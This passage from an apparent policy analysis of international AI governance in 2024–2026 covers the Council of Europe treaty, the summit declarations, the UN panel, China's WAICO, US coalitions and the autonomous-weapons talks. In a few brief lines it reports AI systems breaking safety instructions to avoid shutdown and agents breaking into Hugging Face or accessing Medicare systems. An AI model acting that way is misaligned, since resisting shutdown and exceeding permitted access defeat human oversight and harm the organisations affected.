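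The treaty's separate treatment of public authorities and private actors also has an explanation that does not depend on the United States. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers each group. Human rights treaties traditionally place duties on governments, which then regulate companies through their own laws. Some separation would therefore have been normal, although the treaty did not have to give governments so much choice.

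The choice has not weakened the treaty everywhere. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the main duties to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A company selling AI in the EU so faces much the same rules as it would have under option A, and the compromise mainly weakens protection for people in countries that choose the looser method.

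Critics still consider that drawback serious. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear duties for companies could undermine the whole treaty, because companies develop and use so much AI. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged every member state to apply the treaty fully to companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

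Negotiators weakened other parts of the text between December and the final version. They dropped an article protecting whistleblowers. The draft would also have required governments to create ways of banning or suspending certain uses of AI, but the final text requires them only to assess whether they need to. Both passages were in brackets, which usually means that countries had not agreed on them. The drafts do not show who objected, so they give no good reason to attribute these changes to the United States.

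### National security and defence

The final treaty lets governments exempt activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. One option in the December draft would have limited the exemption to "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word. It records the understanding that exempt activities will comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

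Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers security work no matter who does it. A private company that builds a surveillance system for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the treaty, as the agency does. PACE had asked for tighter limits on the exemption.

Both the United States and European governments had an interest in this clause. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Even without US involvement, the EU would have been unlikely to accept a treaty that covered more security work than its own law did.

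The United States had even less to do with the treaty's exclusion of national defence. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts defence outside the organisation's work, and the AI treaty repeats that rule in almost the same words. Negotiators who wanted rules for military AI would have needed another forum.

### Signed but not in force

According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the treaty had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

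The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect at least three months later. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three member-state ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. If enough of them ratified in mid-December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

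The Biden administration signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It did not have to decide then how to treat American companies, because a government can wait until it ratifies to declare this, and the database lists no American declaration. The signature gave the treaty political support and created a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it did not require the United States to change any law.

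A president can also disown an earlier signature. George W. Bush's government did this in 2002 with the treaty on the International Criminal Court, and Trump did it in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons. The database shows no such step for the AI treaty. Trump has little need to do so, since he can leave the treaty unratified.

His opposition is a good explanation for why the United States is unlikely to ratify the treaty soon, but it does not explain why Britain, Canada, Japan and 16 other signatories have not ratified it either. The treaty is only two years old, and even the EU, which already had an AI law to implement it, took 20 months to ratify it. American inaction may reduce the pressure on other countries to ratify, but it cannot stop them from doing so. In that respect the treaty is better designed than the nuclear test ban treaty, which cannot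 take effect until every country on a list that includes the United States has ratified it.

The United States went further with an older Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime. It signed the convention in 2001 and joined after the Senate approved it in 2006, despite not being a member of the organisation. That treaty helped American police obtain evidence from abroad and required few changes to American law. The AI treaty might also require few changes, but it offers the United States no comparable practical benefit.

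The negotiators made concessions before they knew whether the United States would ratify. That was a reasonable risk in 2024, because each government could choose how to apply the treaty to companies, so those that wanted stricter rules gave up little. If the negotiators had weakened the duties on companies for everyone, Europeans would now have less protection and the United States would still be outside the treaty.

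### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Governments have less to lose by signing a summit declaration than by signing a treaty. The first AI summit declaration came from a meeting Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. MeriTalk counts 28 signatories, including the United States and China. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to study these risks together and develop national policies to deal with them, but accepted that those policies might differ.

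| Declaration | Main subject | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access to AI, sustainability and international coordination | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its use for development | Signed | Signed | Signed |

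By the Paris summit, the French government had shifted attention from catastrophic risk towards investment and public benefit. The Paris statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI, and made better coordination of international AI governance one of its priorities. According to the economist Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, 58 countries endorsed the statement, including France, China and India.

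Nawar writes that Washington and London both found the statement unclear in practice and too weak on national security. In public, mainly the British government gave those reasons, and it wanted the text to deal more fully with hard security questions. The American complaint, which Vice President JD Vance made in his speech at the summit, was that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Trump, who had taken office three weeks earlier, but American objections alone do not explain both missing signatures.

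A year later, many people expected the United States to stay out again. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, told reporters on Friday 20 February 2026 that there was a "huge consensus" on the New Delhi Declaration and that he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the United States would apparently not be among them, since Kratsios had just rejected global governance in his New Delhi speech. The declaration came out late on Saturday with American and Chinese support, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

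The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) confirms that the United States endorsed the declaration. It has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's count of 88 endorsements and Nawar's count of 86 countries are lower, probably because more governments joined after the summit. An earlier official list, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), also includes the United States. It has 89 names, lacking only Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

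The New Delhi text gave Washington little to oppose. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, calls for cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", and never uses the words "governance", "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi text says only that better understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. Its practical proposals, all voluntary, include a charter on wider access to AI, a shared collection of security tools and a network of scientific institutions.

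Nawar concludes that the United States rejected the Paris text because it could lead to international limits, and accepted the New Delhi text because it would not. The difference in wording supports him, but both texts were voluntary, so the Paris statement could not have forced American companies to do anything. Timing may also have mattered, since a new administration had reason in Paris to break publicly with Biden's approach, and less reason a year later to offend India over a declaration with no legal effect.

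It is harder to show that Washington caused the softer wording. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, eight days before the summit's official opening. That draft differs from the final version only in minor edits, so the United States won no important change after that date. American officials may have influenced earlier drafts, or India may have avoided words it knew they would reject. But India also wanted a declaration about development, and China and Russia, which both endorsed the declaration, often insist on national sovereignty. The move away from catastrophic risk had already begun in the Paris declaration, which the United States refused to sign.

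The missing American signature in Paris is therefore the clearest effect that the United States caused by itself, and it did not change the text that other countries signed. More countries signed the New Delhi declaration, partly because it required less of them. An international AI body would need at least some of the language on risk and governance that the summit declarations dropped over time.

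### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments have also cooperated on AI testing without a treaty. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes to evaluate advanced models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network of such institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

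In early joint exercises, the institutes ran the same tests on the same models and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. Two governments might therefore disagree about whether a model was dangerous simply because they had tested it differently. An agreement that required tests before a model's release would depend on solving this problem.

Political changes in 2025 altered the institutes' names more than their work. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. All three dropped the word "safety". The Trump administration disliked the word, but Britain dropped it first, so that dislike was at most part of the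 reason.

The United States continued the technical work while it was attacking global governance. In 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would help develop secure standards for AI agents.

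This form of cooperation suits Washington because it creates no new legal duties and gives no one authority over American companies. But China was not a founding member of the network, and the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer or national law gives them access. Any government can also withdraw by telling its staff to stop. Shared tests could make a later treaty easier to carry out, but inspectors would still need a legal right to test the models of a company that refused.

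## The UN panel, China's new organisation and the US-led coalitions

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Nine days after it ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an AI organisation on China's initiative. The United States sent only a working-level official to Geneva and did not join the Shanghai organisation, while building up its own partnerships. None of the new bodies is known to have the power to inspect a data centre or penalise a company, and American opposition only partly explains this.

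| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Reviews the evidence on AI each year | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members, companies and others | Holds a yearly discussion | None |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | At least 34 signatories by the end of July 2026, including China | Works on technical standards and access to AI | None announced |
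| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States | Secures supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | None of its own, though members control exports |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | The United States and 34 others | Promotes light regulation | None |

### What the UN created

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the two would work, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

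The panel's main job is to write a yearly report on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but not which laws to pass. It has no right to demand data from companies or test their models, so it depends on what developers choose to publish. The resolution also limits the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

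The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, but the governments adopt no decisions. The co-chairs of the second meeting, due in New York in May 2027, will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

Those understandings will feed into a wider UN review, at which the General Assembly can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028. He thinks it could lead governments to open talks on an international legal instrument or to shut down the UN's work on AI governance.

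Neither body has a budget of its own. The resolution asks the UN Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. AI companies can therefore help pay for the panel that assesses their products, although all contributions must be disclosed publicly.

### How far American opposition explains the limits

Governments had settled most of these limits before the United States publicly objected. The first draft of the resolution asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat drawing on several UN agencies, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. By June 2025, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the second revision, relied on existing resources.

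Developing countries had objections too. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that in June the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, would not support the draft as it stood. The bloc wanted governments to have the main role and developing countries to get more help with their own AI policies. Oweke, one of the bloc's negotiators, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that it wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on working rules, so they left the panel to write its own.

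The most important late change was to the Dialogue's possible outcome. Under the fourth revision, published on 17 July 2025, governments would have negotiated a declaration on AI governance, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Chan Valverde (2025), who led the talks for Costa Rica, circulated this draft under a "silence procedure", meaning it would stand unless a government objected by the next day. The resolution the Assembly adopted in August replaced the declaration with "common understandings", so at least one government had probably objected.

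The United States may have been among them. Its AI Action Plan, which included complaints about international AI rules, came out six days after the draft. But other governments also had reasons to object. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Russia, Iran and four other countries had tried at the last minute to stop the 2024 pact that ordered the creation of both bodies.

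The United States let the final AI resolution pass without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it insisted on a vote at the same meeting on another text, about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It could therefore have opposed the AI resolution openly, but chose not to.

The United States had changed its approach by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The American representative demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Russia, China and America's European allies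 all voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026). Ukraine abstained over the Russian nominee's links with a state-owned bank. The vote did not change the panel's mandate.

A General Assembly resolution could not have created an AI inspectorate even with American support, because the Assembly can only recommend such a body to states. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, called agreement among 193 countries "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said binding global frameworks were out of reach in the current political climate. The United States is a large part of that climate, and its opposition does more to explain why a stronger body is unlikely to follow than why this one began with so little power.

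### The panel's first report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the panel's appointment. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well but may get it too late to act.

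The panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later the same month. The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

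AI development is also highly concentrated in the United States and China. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, according to panel figures reported in The Indian Express (*Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*). In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel found dozens of instruments for governing AI around the world, but little measurement of whether they work.

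The panel will struggle to keep a yearly report current. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the amount of software work AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months. At those rates, it would grow about three- to eightfold in the year between reports. The panel can publish shorter briefs in the meantime, although Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel is still much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years, partly because governments review and approve parts of them.

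The panel's independence from companies is harder to judge. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. They know the technology well but have an interest in the panel's conclusions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel's report does not explain clearly how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

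Experts from American companies sit on the panel despite American opposition. The United States skipped the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, but in July 2026 it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to Geneva. She spoke mainly about adopting AI and economic growth. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* had predicted that the Dialogue would be much less relevant in the near term because the United States, which leads in AI, had rejected it.

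But American support would not necessarily have turned the Dialogue towards oversight of advanced AI. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is understandable, because a country with few chips or AI specialists suffers from lack of access every day. But it means a UN majority could well create an AI development agency before an inspectorate.

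### China's new organisation

China offered developing countries much of what they had asked for. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

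The 29 original signatories include Kazakhstan and Laos, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. An AI-generated summary from Caixin Global also lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Their signatures brought the total to at least 34. As with the IAEA's Statute, signatures alone may not bring the agreement into force.

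WAICO will be based in Shanghai. It is an independent organisation outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the Chinese government, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. His presence gave the organisation some respectability.

The RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, says WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. WAICO also aims to widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. None of these functions involves inspecting data centres, licensing models or punishing countries that break the rules. WAICO could publish a safety standard, but companies would have to follow it only if a government wrote it into law or customers insisted on it. As announced, WAICO is much closer to a standards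 body with a development programme than to the IAEA.

Beijing promotes WAICO by arguing that a few rich countries should not decide who gets AI. At the UN in September 2025, China warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. American policy gave this argument some force. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down its newest models, which cut off every foreign user, while G7 leaders discussed reserving leading American models for "trusted partners". Many Chinese models, by contrast, are free to download.

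President Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. Guterres praised China's open models as valuable to the world. A poorer country could reasonably join WAICO for these benefits without wanting China to lead AI governance.

Critics think WAICO's purpose is Chinese leadership. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "so-called" organisation three weeks before the signing. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party uses international AI governance to weaken American leadership and gain soft power. Technical standards are one way to do this. If WAICO's members adopt tests and specifications that suit Chinese products, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them, and other suppliers may have to adapt. Stokel-Walker notes that whoever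 writes the benchmarks also decides what counts as safe. China has already put much more effort than Western countries into AI standards at the UN's telecommunications agency.

This criticism is persuasive about China's motives, but the United States also had its own interests in founding the IAEA, and the agency was still useful to other countries. WAICO's bigger weakness is that nothing it has announced would restrain China's own AI companies. It would not have stopped Moonshot AI from releasing Kimi K3, for example. An organisation that helped spread powerful models without checking them could make some risks worse.

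### The American coalitions

The United States has also been gathering partners, mainly to build and sell AI. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

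At the same summit, Jacob Helberg of the State Department presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should view AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Landau said the declaration had more than 20 supporters, while Tanner and colleagues later counted the United States and 34 other countries. Landau also told the summit that countries must "dispel the myth" of global AI governance developing at the UN or WAICO.

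A later administration could still make Pax Silica useful for governance. Its members include the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Together with Taiwan, the members could offer or withhold much of what a country needs to build AI, as O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* requires. The State Department is also planning a system to verify where shipments of chips and minerals come from, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The system is meant to speed up trade, but similar records would help inspectors maintain a register of chips.

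Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked at the G7 summit for an American-led coalition that would set international rules, and Canada agreed, according to The Next Web. The United States leads Pax Silica, but that coalition has no such rules, and its partners do not currently have to accept any limits on advanced AI.

Several governments have joined more than one camp. Kazakhstan became a Pax Silica partner in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Costa Rica and El Salvador, which helped run the UN process, have also joined Pax Silica. These countries seem to want American chips, Chinese training and a vote at the UN, and so far nobody has forced them to choose between them.

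The United States and China both joined the consensus on the statement that G20 innovation ministers issued on 2 September 2026. It supported pro-innovation policies, workforce training, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, presents the statement as the beginnings of Trump's answer to WAICO, but a statement that China joined can hardly be an alliance against China. The two countries can evidently agree on a text about AI when its subject is growth, but this gives little indication of whether they would agree on one that limited what their companies could train.

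### Two institutions founded without the United States

Other international institutions have started work without American membership. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

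His decision nearly ended the protocol, which could take effect only when countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. Without both countries, supporters could reach only 47%, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

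Even without the United States, most countries that kept their targets under the protocol met them, although some did so partly by buying credits from abroad. The EU also built a carbon market in those years that still operates. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Much of the growth came from China and other developing countries that had no targets, so American membership alone would not have stopped it.

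An AI treaty that applied the 55% rule to compute could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together have about 28% of the world's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring a set number of ratifications instead, as the Council of Europe did.

The International Criminal Court tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Countries adopted its founding treaty in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against, and it took effect in 2002. The court can try citizens of countries that never joined, including the United States, if they commit these crimes on a member's territory.

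The United States reacted strongly. A 2002 law lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the court detains. The United States also persuaded around 100 countries to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. After its judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American conduct, the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and another official. In 2021 a new prosecutor gave the American part of the investigation low priority. Trump imposed further sanctions on court officials in 2025.

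American opposition has made the International Criminal Court much weaker against Americans but has not prevented its work elsewhere. The court has been more effective where the United States did not obstruct it. In 2005 the United States abstained rather than veto a Security Council decision to refer the conflict in Darfur, Sudan, to the court, and in 2025 the court convicted a militia leader for crimes there.

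### When most of the industry is in the absent country

Both institutions could do much of their work outside the United States. Kyoto's members could cut their own emissions, and the court could try people from countries that cooperated. But an AI inspectorate without the United States would lack access to most of the sites it needed to inspect. Members could inspect the data centres that American companies run in their territory, but the companies could do their most sensitive training in the United States.

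Sanctions would also be more damaging to an AI body than to the court. An inspectorate would probably need American chips, cloud services and software to test models, and a hostile administration could bar American companies from supplying it.

Foreign governments have more influence over sales, since most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad. A group of countries could let a company sell in their markets only if it had passed agreed tests and reported serious incidents. The company could accept these conditions without Washington's permission. This resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, except that countries would apply the conditions directly to companies instead of certifying the companies' governments.

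The EU already does some of this through its AI Act. Companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. A wider group of countries could recognise the same evaluations, so that companies would not have to repeat them in each market.

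Companies and the American government also have leverage over a coalition's members, however. A company can delay a product in a market with strict rules, and residents may blame their own government. The American government can also restrict access itself, as it did in June 2026 with an order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Each member would then be tempted to relax its conditions in exchange for the newest models. American officials could also threaten tariffs, which would matter more to a small exporting country than to the EU.

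Because a large group would be harder to split, several proposals focus on middle powers, countries such as Britain, Brazil and Canada that have influence but lack an AI industry on the American or Chinese scale. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests "compute coalitions", whose members would share chips and expertise so that they depend less on the United States and China. Other groups would agree on rules for particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes. The UN Dialogue would connect these efforts without trying to control them.

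Even if these countries shared their compute, they would have far less than the United States. According to the UN panel's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have 10% of the computing power in the largest clusters, less than a seventh of the American share. But testing a model usually takes much less compute than training one, so a coalition could probably afford a good independent testing centre long before it could afford a competitor to OpenAI.

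Costa Rica made a more modest proposal in Geneva for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, under which countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House thinks governments could do this even as political tensions rise, because the work is mostly technical. It also accepts that the UN's approach cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

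Compatible incident reports may be the most useful place to start. If OpenAI had to report incidents quickly as a condition of selling in Australia, Japan and the EU, those governments could warn one another without a treaty involving the United States. Australia might then have heard about the Medicare access sooner.

Control over sales gives governments much less influence over models that are not for sale. The Australian incident involved an agent in use inside OpenAI, and a developer may have its most capable model for months before offering it to customers. Foreign governments could threaten to ban the company's other products unless it let inspectors see that model. But such a ban would greatly harm their own citizens, and the US government could order the company to refuse the inspection.

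## Autonomous weapons talks and voluntary rules for military AI

The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence, and the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue cover only non-military AI. Separate talks on military AI began in 2014 and deal mainly with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. On 21 November 2026, 128 countries agreed to take two more years to work out an international instrument on these weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States had opposed a binding instrument. It used to promote voluntary principles instead, but in February 2026 it declined to sign some of these as well.

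### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The CCW has separate protocols for particular weapons, and its members can choose which to accept. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and the United States later joined it. Supporters of new rules want a similar protocol on autonomous weapons.

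Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 members can block an agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, although its members agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

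A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. In 2019, CCW members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Many countries hoped to start treaty negotiations at the December 2021 review conference, but Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that members agreed only to keep talking. Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition for the failure.

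In November 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty. The last phrase let both sides work on the same text, which could become either a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Reaching Critical Will reports that in September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, including 66 CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Those 66 were just over half the membership.

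The experts finished in early September 2026, when the Dutch government, which chaired the group, announced that all 128 countries had agreed on a text (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* says that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. Earlier in the year, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

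The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No country has a veto there, but the Assembly cannot make CCW members negotiate. The first resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 164 votes to 5, and the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* does not list the United States among the countries that opposed it or abstained. The Assembly passed a stronger resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) says the resolution stopped short of ordering treaty negotiations because a few countries, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed them.

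In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Its statement gives only the number of votes in favour and does not show how the United States voted. American support would have been surprising, because the United States had voted against two other resolutions on military AI ten months earlier.

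### Two weapons under the proposed rules

The experts' draft combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the role of humans, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets and where, for how long and on what scale armies could use them.

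Under the ICRC's approach, a warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be legal, provided that the crew supervised it and kept it off when civilian aircraft were nearby. The gun attacks only missiles, works close to the ship and stops when the crew turns it off. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it 6 km away, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. A sailor who had to approve every shot might use up most of that time.

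Now suppose that an army releases small drones over a town for a day, with software that attacks anyone it classifies as an enemy fighter. The town contains 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, and the software classifies 99% of each group correctly. If the drones scan everyone once, they will attack:

100 × 0.99 = 99 fighters

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 civilians

More than half of the people attacked would be civilians, even though the software is right 99% of the time. The ICRC would ban these drones whatever their accuracy, because they target people. A fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded is legally protected from attack, and recognising this requires understanding the situation. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that current systems struggle with context and that the risk of misidentifying targets is "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding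 Killer Robot Rules*.

The United States could also regard an attack with these drones as illegal, because the laws of war already prohibit attacks that do not distinguish fighters from civilians. The disagreement is about more accurate drones. If the software classified 99.99% of each group correctly, the drones would attack about one civilian for every 100 fighters. Many attacks planned by humans have a worse ratio, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But it is difficult to know the accuracy in advance. An army might measure 99.99% on a test range, but accuracy could be lower in a real town, where enemies change their clothes and civilians carry tools that look like guns.

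Many weapons fall between these examples, such as a drone that circles over a battlefield until it detects a target. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. An ordinary truck becomes a military target only through its use, so a drone that attacked trucks on its own would break the rule even though it did not target people.

The draft that the ICRC reviewed before the experts' final session contained neither of these stricter rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft for reflecting areas where countries had converged, but recommended adding both the ban on targeting people and the limit to objectives that are military by nature (ICRC summary of the paper, 2026). A treaty based on the draft alone might therefore allow the drones over the town if their user could show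 that they behaved predictably.

### The Geneva conference

CCW members hold a review conference every five years. They came to the Geneva conference on 16 November 2026 with very different proposals for what to do with the experts' text.

| Proposal | Time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
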